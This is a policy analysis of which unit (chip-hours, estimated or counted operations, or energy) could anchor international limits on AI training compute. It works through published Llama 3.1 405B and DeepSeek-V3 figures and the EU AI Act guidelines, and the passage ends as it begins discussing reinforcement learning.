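# Chip-hours, Operations or Energy as the Unit for International Limits on AI Training

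## What a training limit counts and the four candidate units

An AI model such as a large language model gets its abilities from training, in which a computer runs the model over a very large body of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes. Several proposed international agreements would cap training compute for any one model. A cap needs a unit in which the parties can declare the amount and inspectors can check it. The four candidates are hours of chip time, operations estimated from the model's design and data, operations counted by the hardware itself, and electrical energy.

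Proposals to limit training compute start from the fact that no instrument measures how dangerous a model is. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, explains why compute is a usable proxy. As training compute increases, prediction error falls fairly smoothly and practical ability rises less smoothly. Developers cannot train a model without compute, and they can estimate the amount before a run starts. Frontier training compute costs millions of dollars, so a high threshold does not affect universities or small firms. The article also lists "verifiable after training" among compute's advantages, but most of the problems with units involve that verification.

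Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, though. The same article cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months, or multiplying it by roughly 2.5 each year. A fixed limit therefore allows more capable models each year. The parties would have to revise the limit whichever unit they chose, because all four measure the inputs to training rather than the capability of the resulting model.

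The thresholds already in law rely on developers to report their own training runs. The EU AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, and the company calculates its own total and notifies the European Commission. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, also told companies to report their largest runs. Self-reporting may be enough for a regulator who can demand a company's records, but it is harder to rely on between rival states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that the party trying to defeat verification is a government with ample resources.

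### What governments had agreed by late November 2026

The US-China talks of autumn 2026 do not appear to have reached the choice of a unit. After a summit in late September, the two countries announced a dialogue on what Washington now calls "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology-policy consultant Paul Triolo says the two sides must agree on a threshold for how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in remarks carried by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing models before release. On November 20 President Trump announced "joint guardrails" with President Xi. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*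 (2026) gives no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page text, on September 29. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises its four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of these is a quantity of computing, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not specify a single testing method. An executive order of the same day asked for a proposed federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days, and that definition could in principle include a compute figure. Under China's binding rules, the key question is whether a company offers a generative AI service to the public, according to the analyst Poe Zhao, interviewed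 in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

Governments do put numbers on AI hardware in export controls, and the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips on November 16, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But export rules of this kind rate chips rather than measure training runs.

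Limits on training itself appear in proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of these, four of which give figures. The thresholds for outright prohibition range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, with the lowest in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

### Operations, speed and precision

FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that a computer performs on numbers with a fractional part. It is a total. FLOP/s, operations per second, is a speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the speedometer reading. (Some rules also name integer operations, since chips can do AI arithmetic in whole numbers too.)

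Proposals sometimes cap both total operations and operations per second. In Koopmanschap and Barten's table, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* has strict limits of 10²⁷ FLOP and 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Hardware running at that speed would need 10⁷ seconds, about 116 days, to reach the total. An inspector can check the speed cap by counting chips and looking up their ratings, but checking the cap on the total requires a record of what the equipment did over weeks or months.

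Precision, the number of bits used to store each number, complicates both. A chip can use 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits (in formats such as FP32, FP16, FP8, INT8 and FP4), and it usually performs more operations per second with fewer bits. The field's yardstick is Nvidia's H100, an accelerator (a chip built for AI arithmetic) that peaks at 990 trillion operations per second in FP16 and about twice that in FP8. An "H100-equivalent" is computing capacity equal to one H100 at its 16-bit speed.

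If a developer switches a training run from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, the operation count stays the same, but the chip time can fall by up to half. A limit in operations therefore has to specify whether an 8-bit operation counts as a full operation. Total Processing Performance (TPP), a chip rating from US export rules, handles this by multiplying speed in trillions of operations per second by bit length, which gives the H100 a rating of 15,840 in either format.

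There is also more than one way to count operations. *Model operations* are those the training algorithm requires, each counted once. For an ordinary dense language model, the rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data: two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. Training a model of 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore requires about 10²⁵ operations. *Hardware operations* are those the chips execute. Developers short of memory often discard intermediate results and compute them again later. If they redo the whole prediction step, the chips perform eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six, so the hardware count is a third higher for the same run, even though both counts are accurate.

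*Utilisation* is the model operations as a share of the operations the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time. It is always below 100% because chips wait for data, for memory and for one another.

### Two identities

An accelerator-hour (also chip-hour or GPU-hour) is one accelerator in use for one hour. It converts to operations as follows:

operations = accelerator-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

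An inspector with access to the site can count the chips, log the hours and, if they know the number format, look up the peak speed on the data sheet. They can't observe utilisation directly, so they have to take it from the developer's own logs. Checking it independently is circular, because calculating utilisation requires knowing the model operations, which is what the inspector is trying to determine.

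At realistic values, an inspector can confirm the exact number of chip-hours and still not know whether a run was legal under a limit of 10²⁵ operations. A run of 7 million H100-hours of 16-bit training performs 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations at 30% utilisation, 10²⁵ at 40% and 1.2 × 10²⁵ at 50%. If the developer secretly used 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, the total would be about 2 × 10²⁵.

Energy has its own identity:

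energy = accelerator-hours × average power per chip + cooling and other overhead

A meter at the site boundary measures total energy use, the left-hand side of the equation. It cannot show the average power per chip, because it also counts the fans, pumps, network switches and ordinary processors around the accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws roughly 10 megawatts, or 1 kilowatt per chip. At that rate, the 7 million chip-hours above would use about 7 gigawatt-hours.

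Meters on individual racks would exclude much of the overhead, but the inspector still wouldn't know the energy per operation, which is needed to convert energy to operations. It equals average power divided by the product of peak speed and utilisation, and is about 2.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in the example. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the accelerator, its firmware and its cooling. It also varies with the number format and the data, neither of which a power meter shows.

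The table sets the four units side by side.

| Unit | Where the figure comes from | What it covers | What an inspector still needs to reach model operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator-hours | Number of chips and time in use | All work on those chips | Utilisation and number format |
| Estimated operations | Model design and amount of training data | The declared run only | Proof that the design and data are the real ones |
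| Counted operations | Performance counters, circuits in the chip that record its activity | Everything the chip executes, repeats included | The share that is training, less the repeats |
| Metered energy | Electricity meters | All work, plus overhead | Energy per operation |

### The legal unit, the declaration and the signal

A treaty has a unit in which its drafters write the limit, a figure or set of figures that each declarant reports, and a signal that the inspector measures. These need not be the same quantity, but people arguing about the "right" unit often conflate them.

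In the EU system, the limit and the developer's report are both in operations, and nobody routinely takes a physical measurement. Scher and Thiergart describe an arrangement in which the limit, the declaration and the inspection each count something different. The limit is a total of training operations, and the declaration is a register of the jobs each chip has run. The inspector confirms entries in the register, partly by re-running some of the declared work, and then checks whether enough unexplained chip-hours remain to hide a prohibited run. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting.

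This separation makes the choice of unit somewhat less critical. Energy might still serve as a cross-check on declared hours even if it is a poor unit for the treaty text, and operations might suit the text even if no instrument measures them directly. But every step from signal to declaration to limit needs a conversion, and each conversion brings in one of the unseen terms above, so a treaty that omits the conversion factors leaves part of its limit unspecified.

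### Training and everything else

Chip-hours, counters and energy record everything a machine does, not just training, a problem that estimated operations avoid. Much of a data centre's work is *inference*, which means running a finished model to answer users. A single answer takes very little computing compared with training, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* observes that the total across all users of a popular system can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude.

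A site with 10,000 H100s running all year logs 87.6 million accelerator-hours. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ operations would take up 8% of those hours, and a run of 10²⁴ less than 1%. Even an accurate yearly total can establish that a site complied only if that total is below the limit. A busy commercial site will be far above it, so its operator has to show what the hours were used for. An estimate from model design, by contrast, covers only the run the developer declared and gives no information about a second run nearby.

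Training and inference are hard to tell apart from outside. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to classify jobs by power consumption if a determined state wanted to hide them, though temporary access to the code would help. They see more promise in restricting the network. Chips training a model together must constantly exchange large sets of corrections, while a model answering questions sends out only text. Inspectors could therefore allow fast links within a group of, say, 128 chips and only very slow links out of it, which would keep inference workable but make a large training run inefficient.

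The boundary also depends partly on definitions. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* finds no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage on general data. The EU AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Generating that data involves running a finished model to produce text, which looks like inference on the hardware. Two honest declarants could report different totals for the same model until the treaty specifies what to include.

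### Three tests for a unit

A unit is verifiable if an inspector who distrusts the declarant can arrive at the same figure, within a stated margin, from evidence the declarant does not control. The check must also protect the declarant's secrets, or no state with a leading laboratory will accept it. These requirements can conflict. Re-running declared work provides strong evidence but, as Scher and Thiergart point out, it requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak what it is given.

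*Does it keep its meaning across chip generations and precisions?* A unit passes if training the same model on the same data gives the same figure on today's chips in 16-bit numbers and on chips from five years later in 4-bit numbers, or if a published conversion makes the two figures agree. Chip-hours and energy would both fall as chips improve, so a limit in either unit loosens each year unless the parties keep revising it. Model operations would stay the same, as long as the treaty settles how to count operations in shorter number formats.

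*How hard is it to understate?* The measure is the ratio of the true amount to the lowest figure that a capable, dishonest declarant could get accepted. If the ratio is 1.5, a written limit of 10²⁴ operations in practice allows 1.5 × 10²⁴, and the parties can compensate by writing a lower limit. A unit passes if the ratio is small and known, and if pushing it higher would either cost the cheat more than the hidden computing is worth or leave traces of tampering. An unknown ratio is worse than a large known one, because the parties can't set a safety margin for it.

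The third test applies only to chips the inspector knows about, so no choice of unit helps with undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out if a state tries to conceal them, and at 40% utilisation the smallest of these could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about a month.

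## Two published training runs stated in every unit

In 2024 Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek each published enough about one large training run to state its size in operations, accelerator-hours and, less precisely, energy. The models, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, are no longer among the leading ones, but they are useful to compare because the companies built them so differently. Llama 3.1 405B uses every parameter on every token, and Meta trained it in 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek-V3 uses about one parameter in 18 on each token, and DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers.

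### Six operations per parameter per token

The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token comes from the large matrices that hold most of a language model's parameters. The two operations for the prediction are a multiplication and an addition, because the chip multiplies each parameter by an input number and adds the product to a running sum. The four for the corrections come from two more matrix multiplications of the same size in each layer, as the chip works backwards through the model. One finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which the layer below needs for its own correction. The other finds how the error depends on the parameters themselves. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the three multiplications separately, as Fprop, Dgrad and Wgrad. Written as a formula, the rule is:

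model operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek-V3 is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token to only a few of its many sub-networks ("experts"). The parameter count in the formula therefore includes only the active parameters, those that process a given token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, follows this convention in its table of open models.

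The formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with others in the same passage, because attention multiplies data by data and so has no parameters to count. Attention takes about 12 × layers × width × passage length operations per token, where the width is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token. Counting only the comparisons with earlier tokens, which are the ones a language model needs, halves that figure. For Llama 3.1 405B, with 126 layers, a width of 16,384 and passages of 8,192 tokens, attention adds 8% to the formula's result on the full count and 4% on the half count.

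The omission is larger for small models. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on 15 trillion tokens, *UberWeb* gets 7.2 × 10²³ operations from the formula, while *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) lists 9.46 × 10²³, or 31% more. Counting attention in full would explain most of the difference.

### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens and 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The formula yields 3.79 × 10²⁵, but Meta probably used the same formula, so the agreement doesn't confirm its total. The model card, reproduced in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, gives 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model, out of 39.3 million for all three sizes. The 405B model's hours equal 78 days of continuous use of 16,384 chips, the most Meta used.

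Dividing the run's operations by its accelerator-hours gives 1.23 × 10¹⁸ operations per accelerator-hour, or 341 trillion per second for each accelerator. Nvidia puts the H100's peak at 989 trillion per second in BF16, a 16-bit format that runs at the same speed as FP16. The implied utilisation is therefore about 35%, below the 38 to 43% that Meta reports.

The gap is fairly easy to explain, perhaps too easy. Meta gives a speed of 400 trillion operations per second per chip for its main configuration of 16,384 chips. At that speed the run should have taken 26.3 million chip-hours, which leaves 4.5 million to explain. Meta also describes a later stage that trained on passages of up to 128,000 tokens and used about 800 billion tokens, apparently on top of the 15.6 trillion. At the 380 trillion operations per second that Meta lists for long passages, this stage adds 1.4 million chip-hours. Meta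 also logged 466 interruptions in one 54-day period and says only that effective training time was above 90%. If it was exactly 90%, the total matches the declared 30.8 million chip-hours.

The inputs are too imprecise to justify such a close match. The 90% is a minimum, and the operation count could easily be higher. Nvidia's benchmark instructions for the same model give 2.17 × 10¹⁶ operations per 8,192-token passage, 9% above the formula, apparently because they include attention. If Meta's 400 trillion also includes attention, the main stage alone takes 28.7 million hours, and much less remains for downtime and long passages. An outsider cannot tell which of several plausible explanations for the 30.84 million hours is right. The 4.5 million hours left to those explanations is a large amount, since DeepSeek used 2.8 million for the whole of DeepSeek-V3.

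Energy is harder to verify. At the H100's rated 700 watts, the declared hours come to 21.6 gigawatt-hours. The model card also lists greenhouse gas emissions of 8,930 tonnes for the 405B model, but these are not an independent check on energy, because Meta evidently calculated them by multiplying the hours by a constant. Dividing the emissions by hours × 700 watts gives between 411 and 416 grams per kilowatt-hour for all three model sizes. A reader asked about the method on Hugging Face, in *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint of training*, and found that the card's link for it led to a paper apparently about Google.

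The 22 gigawatt-hours cover only the accelerators, which probably used less than that, because chips draw less than their rated power while they wait for data or for a restart. The site as a whole probably used more than 22 gigawatt-hours. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes two ordinary processors for every eight accelerators, 7,500 storage servers and a three-layer network, all of which draw power, and the building needs cooling. At the 1 kilowatt per chip that Koopmanschap and Barten assume for a whole facility, the run would have used 31 gigawatt-hours.

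### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek reports 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Anyone can verify both parameter counts from the layer sizes in the technical report. Each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 × 2,048 numbers, or 44 million parameters. Each of 58 layers has 257 experts, which makes 656 billion parameters in all, but a token passes through only nine experts per layer, which together hold 23 billion parameters across the 58 layers. The other 14 billion or so active parameters are outside the experts and are used for every token.

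The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations when applied to the active parameters. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 2.664 million hours on H800 chips for pre-training, 119,000 for the extension to longer passages and 5,000 for post-training, totaling 2.788 million. The pre-training figure is exactly 14.8 times the 180,000 hours that DeepSeek quotes per trillion tokens, so it appears to be that rate multiplied by a token count rather than a sum of logged hours. If so, comparing the hours with the tokens cannot verify either figure.

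The result is again 1.23 × 10¹⁸ operations per accelerator-hour. Calculating utilisation requires the chip's peak speed, which DeepSeek does not state. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. It has slower links between chips but is usually said to do arithmetic at the same speed. If so, utilisation is 35% measured against the 16-bit peak and 17% measured against the 8-bit peak, which Nvidia gives as 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100.

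DeepSeek ran most of the matrix multiplications in FP8 but kept attention, the output layer and a few other parts in 16 or 32 bits. Utilisation measured against a peak that reflects this mixture would fall between the two percentages, nearer the lower one. To calculate it, an inspector would need to know the number format of each part of the model.

The operation count is also somewhat uncertain. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, estimate that training took about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 222 billion from the formula. The higher count raises utilisation to 39% of the 16-bit peak. Attention probably accounts for most of the difference. DeepSeek also trained a small extra module that predicts one token further ahead and can be discarded after training, and the formula's 37 billion parameters may not include it.

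DeepSeek repeated some calculations to save memory, which adds roughly 3% to its count of hardware operations, judging by the sizes of the layers involved. Meta avoided such repeats when training on its 8,192-token passages. Hardware operations and model operations are therefore close in these two runs, whereas full recomputation would make them differ by one-third.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 (pre-training) |
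|---|---|---|
| Parameters used on each token | 405 billion | 37 billion of 671 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Operations by the formula | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Accelerator-hours | 30.84 million (H100) | 2.664 million (H800) |
| Operations per accelerator-hour | 1.23 × 10¹⁸ | 1.23 × 10¹⁸ |
| Utilisation, 16-bit peak | 35% | 35% |
| Utilisation, 8-bit peak | Does not apply | 17% |
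| Chip energy at 700 watts | 21.6 GWh | 1.9 GWh, if the H800 has the same rating |

### Checking one declared unit against another

If a declarant or a careless regulator put all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters into the formula instead of the 37 billion that are active, the result would be 6.0 × 10²⁵ operations, 18 times the correct figure and well above the total for Llama 3.1 405B. The accelerator-hours show that this total is impossible. To perform that many operations in 2.664 million hours, each chip would have had to run at 6,200 trillion operations per second, more than three times its 8-bit peak.

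Multiplying chip-hours by peak speed gives the maximum number of operations a run could have performed, which is sometimes enough to show that it stayed below a limit. At the 16-bit peak, DeepSeek's full 2.788 million hours allow at most 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, so the hours would be sufficient proof if the chips had used only 16-bit numbers. But the chips also ran in FP8, which doubles the maximum to 2.0 × 10²⁵, so an inspector also needs evidence that utilisation was below about 50%.

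The identical rate of 1.23 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip-hour is mostly a coincidence, so it is unreliable as a standard conversion. FP8 could in theory double the speed of DeepSeek's chips, but lower utilisation offset roughly the whole gain. The model's experts were spread over many machines and had to exchange a great deal of data, so DeepSeek assigned 20 of the H800's 132 processing units to that traffic instead of arithmetic. The match also depends on the formula used to count operations. With the computation per token that Zhao and colleagues give for both models, the rates differ by 12%.

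The rate changes by much more than that within DeepSeek's own record. DeepSeek extended the model to longer passages by training it for 1,000 steps on passages of 32,000 tokens and another 1,000 on passages of 128,000. Multiplying out the batch sizes gives about 126 billion tokens, for which DeepSeek declares 119,000 hours. That is over five times as many hours per token as in the main stage, so the formula's operations per hour drop to a fifth. The formula has no term for attention, which takes more operations per token as passages get longer, so it misses work the chips were doing.

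Comparing the two units can catch a declarant who understates one and reports the other truthfully, provided the understatement is large. If Meta had declared half its operations and all its hours, utilisation would have been 17%, which looks suspicious for a 16-bit run. But DeepSeek's record also gives 17% at the 8-bit peak, so an inspector who didn't know the format couldn't tell the false declaration from an honest FP8 run. A declarant who halved both figures would pass every check of this kind, because the ratio would not change.

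### Newer runs

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of data filtering as a safeguard for open-weight models, measured an average of 558 trillion operations per second on each H100 during training, or 2.0 × 10¹⁸ per hour. This is over 60% more than either 2024 run achieved on chips of the same generation. Part of the difference is that 558 trillion is a running speed, while the 2024 rates average over every declared hour, including stoppages. The study calculated its figure of 15,632 GPU-hours for end-to-end training from the measured speed, so it is not an independent measurement. The study also uses 794.5 trillion operations per second as an H100's practical maximum, instead of the data-sheet peak of 989 trillion. This choice alone raises utilisation from 56% to 70%.

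At the other end, *LinMix* (2026), a paper on mixing training data, reports runs on Nvidia's GH200, which pairs an H100-class accelerator with an ordinary processor. Two models of different designs, each with a nominal 1 billion parameters, took 233 and 272 GPU-hours to train on 32 billion tokens. The formula gives both runs the same number of operations, so their rates are about 0.8 and 0.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per GPU-hour. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 1.1 × 10¹⁸. The researchers used default code without special optimisation. These rates are approximate because the parameter counts are rounded.

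The fastest of these runs was nearly three times as fast as the slowest, even though the records are honest and all the runs used the same generation of chip. Large commercial runs probably vary less, because wasted hours cost much more. Still, an inspector who knew only the chip-hours, and not the code or the model, would have to allow for a range of about that size.

Newer chips and shorter number formats should widen the gap. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra, from June 2026, with a recipe based on the FP4 number format. The model has 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active. The copy of the model card hosted by FriendliAI lists around 20 trillion training tokens, so the formula gives 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, twice the figure for DeepSeek-V3. The card doesn't list accelerator-hours or energy use.

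The run would have taken 5.4 million hours at the 2024 rate, but there is little reason to expect that rate. Tom's Hardware reports Nvidia's claim that FP4 operations run four times as fast as BF16 on its GB200 chips and up to six times as fast on the GB300. Those chips are also faster than the H100 in BF16. Real training gains less than the peak figures imply, as DeepSeek's experience with FP8 suggests, so the true number could be anywhere in a wide range below 5.4 million hours. The operation count can be calculated without any of this information. Its weakness is the token figure, because the card lists a dataset of 14.8 trillion tokens but training used more than that, so some of the data must have been repeated. An estimate based on the dataset's size would be 26% too low.

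### What an outsider could have checked

The parameter count is the only input that an outsider can confirm for both 2024 models. The companies released the models, and the layer sizes in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* give 406 billion parameters, while DeepSeek's give 671 billion and 37 billion.

The only evidence for the token counts is the companies' own statements. Neither company released its training data, and a finished model contains no simple record of how much text it was trained on. Operations are proportional to tokens, so a developer who declared half the true number of tokens would halve the declared operations, and nothing in the published model would reveal this. The companies also reported the hours, utilisation and chip counts themselves. The energy figures are the chip's power rating multiplied by the declared hours, so there is no measurement to check.

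DeepSeek's figure of 180,000 hours per trillion tokens comes closest to being testable. Someone with a cluster of H800s and the same software could train the model on a small share of the tokens and time it. In practice, an outsider would have needed DeepSeek's help, because the company used an in-house training framework. A successful test would confirm the rate, but not the number of tokens DeepSeek had used.

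Nemotron 3 Ultra's training data is easier to check, but its hardware use is harder to check. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra Technical Report* announces the release of the model, training recipes and data, and NVIDIA's *LLM Info* puts the published pre-training data for the Nemotron family at over 10 trillion tokens. An outsider can count those tokens, but not how many times the model saw each one. Without the chip-hours, an outsider also can't check an estimate of operations against a second unit.

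None of the three large records covers the experiments that came before the final run. DeepSeek says its hours exclude earlier research, some of which is described in the technical report. To test FP8, DeepSeek trained models of two sizes on about a trillion tokens and compared them with 16-bit versions. The larger size resembled DeepSeek-V2, which has 21 billion active parameters, so the two runs at that size would have taken about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, or 8% of the main run. Whether a legal total includes such work depends on the rule, but the work uses chip-hours either way. *LinMix* does report a total for its whole project, 51,000 GPU-hours, of which preliminary work and failed jobs took about 17,000.

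## The EU AI Act guidelines and operations estimated by the developer

DeepSeek chose for itself what to count when it left its FP8 experiments out of its declared hours. For developers in the EU, an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) now covers how to estimate training compute under the AI Act, with examples of what they should include and what they may leave out. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

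The Commission does not appear to have revised the guidelines. Its official download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), is dated 18 July 2025 and lists no later version. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm update, dates the guidelines to both April and July 2026 but gives the same 10²³ threshold.

### Two thresholds and an estimate in advance

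The lower threshold is 10²³ operations. The Commission presumes that a model above it is "general-purpose" if it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. One exception is a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that can only transcribe speech. The Commission chose 10²³ because it is typical of models with one billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the preliminary figure was 10²². The Commission raised it after deciding that the smallest models among its examples, which came from academic and non-profit groups, were unrepresentative.

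The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

Neither figure is a limit, and a company may exceed 10²⁵ operations by any amount. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using compute in this way, to identify models that deserve further scrutiny. A wrong estimate under the EU system puts a model in the wrong regulatory category, which the Commission can correct later, but under a treaty the same error could determine whether a state was in breach.

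Developers have to estimate the total training compute before the large pre-training run begins, since they will have planned the run and allocated chips to it by then. If the estimate reaches 10²⁵ operations, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and describing how they got it. If it doesn't, they must keep track of compute for as long as they develop the model, because later training adds to the same total. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research centre, suggests that developers typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run that they will cross the threshold. In a treaty, an estimate this early would give inspectors time to arrange monitoring and a figure they could later hold the declarant to.

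The 10²⁵ threshold is already dated. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10²⁶ because the current figure would capture too many older models. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But two months later, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

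### Two methods and a 30% margin

The guidelines let developers choose how to estimate training operations. The hardware-based method converts chip time to operations using the chips' peak speed and utilisation. The architecture-based method counts the operations in each pass through the model. For a large dense language model, this comes to about six operations per parameter per training token.

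One of the Commission's worked examples suggests how much the two methods' results can differ. For a language model with 1 billion parameters and 370,000 H100-hours, the Commission assumes 50% utilisation and gets 6.5 × 10²³ operations. The six-operation formula gives only a third of that figure with 36 trillion training tokens, the largest number given for any other model in the annex. To match the Commission's figure, the developer would have needed 108 trillion tokens. It seems more likely that utilisation was far below 50%, or that some of the hours went on work the formula misses, such as running a larger model to teach the small one.

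In another example, a developer trained a model of 2.6 billion parameters with 164 passes over 61 billion tokens, and the Commission counts all 10 trillion tokens. A developer who counted each token only once would report less than 1% of the correct total.

The annex also has what looks like a slip in a footnote. The formula leaves out attention, and the footnote describes this as negligible if the model has far more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in a passage. Practically every language model meets that condition: a billion parameters would allow passages of nearly 12 billion tokens. The comparison should be with the model's width. A standard design has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, so attention adds a fraction of roughly

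passage length ÷ (12 × width)

to the formula's result, if it compares each token only with earlier ones. For Llama 3.1 405B this is 4% on passages of 8,192 tokens but about two-thirds on passages of 128,000. A developer who relied on the footnote could leave out that extra work in good faith.

Whichever method developers use, the estimate must be accurate, "in the providers' best judgement", to within 30% of the reported figure, and they must document their assumptions and uncertainties. A developer who reports 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations may therefore have used up to 1.29 × 10²⁵. Two developers with identical runs could honestly report figures that differ by a factor of nearly 1.9 if one overestimated and the other underestimated.

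### What goes into the total

Under the Commission's guidelines, developers count only the compute that directly contributes to changes in the model's parameters towards the lower threshold of 10²³ operations. For the upper threshold of 10²⁵, they generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

The table gives the wide definition, with an example of how much each item can change the total. Some of the percentages are shares of chip-hours, because the developers published no other figures.

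| Work | Towards 10²⁵ | How much leaving it out lowers the total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts, including repeated data | By over 95% of chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Longer passages and fine-tuning | Counts | By 4% of chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Post-training with reinforcement learning | Counts | By about 20% for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | By 53% in the example below |
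| Exploratory and failed experiments | Does not count | By 7% for DeepSeek's larger FP8 tests; by a third of *LinMix*'s GPU-hours, including its failed jobs |
| Training of a model whose parameters the developer reuses | Counts | By 90% in the example below |
| Training of a "teacher" model | Does not count | By more than half if the teacher was the larger run |
| Recomputation to save memory | Does not count | By up to 25% of hardware operations |

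Generating synthetic data can take more operations than the training itself when a large model produces text for a small one. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model of 405 billion parameters needs 8.1 × 10²³ operations to produce a trillion tokens. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ by the formula. If those trillion synthetic tokens are part of the training data, a developer who leaves out the operations used to generate them declares less than half of the total. The omission is larger if some of the generated text was discarded, because that text counts too. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, and all 100 count.

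However, the operations used to generate synthetic data are not counted if the data is publicly accessible. The Commission excludes them because other developers may be unable to tell public synthetic text from the rest of the internet. But a company could then remove the 8.1 × 10²³ operations from its total by publishing the dataset, without changing the computing or the model. A treaty could close this gap by requiring whoever generates the data to count those operations, whether or not the data is published.

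Under the guidelines, a developer who starts from an earlier model's parameters must also count the compute that produced them. A developer who used 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B further would have a cumulative total of 4.2 × 10²⁵. Declaring only the new operations would lower the figure by 90% and take it below the threshold. If the developer instead trains a new model to imitate the old one, a technique called distillation, the compute used to train the old model does not count. The compute used to generate the old model's text for this purpose does count, unless the text is public. In a treaty, excluding the old model's training would let a state use one model just under the limit to train another just under the limit.

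According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is 1.27 × 10²⁵ operations, so another company could use more than the entire systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations to modify that model and still not meet the test. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that if the company cannot know the original figure, the test for a systemic-risk model becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations. For a very large model, the rule is therefore stricter when the company doesn't know the original training compute.

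The guidelines cover abandoned runs in less detail. They exclude compute that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans", and this exclusion probably applies to a failed pre-training run that the developer restarts from scratch. If the developer keeps some of the parameters from the failed run, the compute that produced them should count. An inspector would need to see the developer's saved copies of the model to know whether any parameters were reused.

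### Reinforcement learning

In pre-training, the developer knows before the run begins how many tokens the model will process. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data. It produces several attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The cycle then repeats with the updated model.

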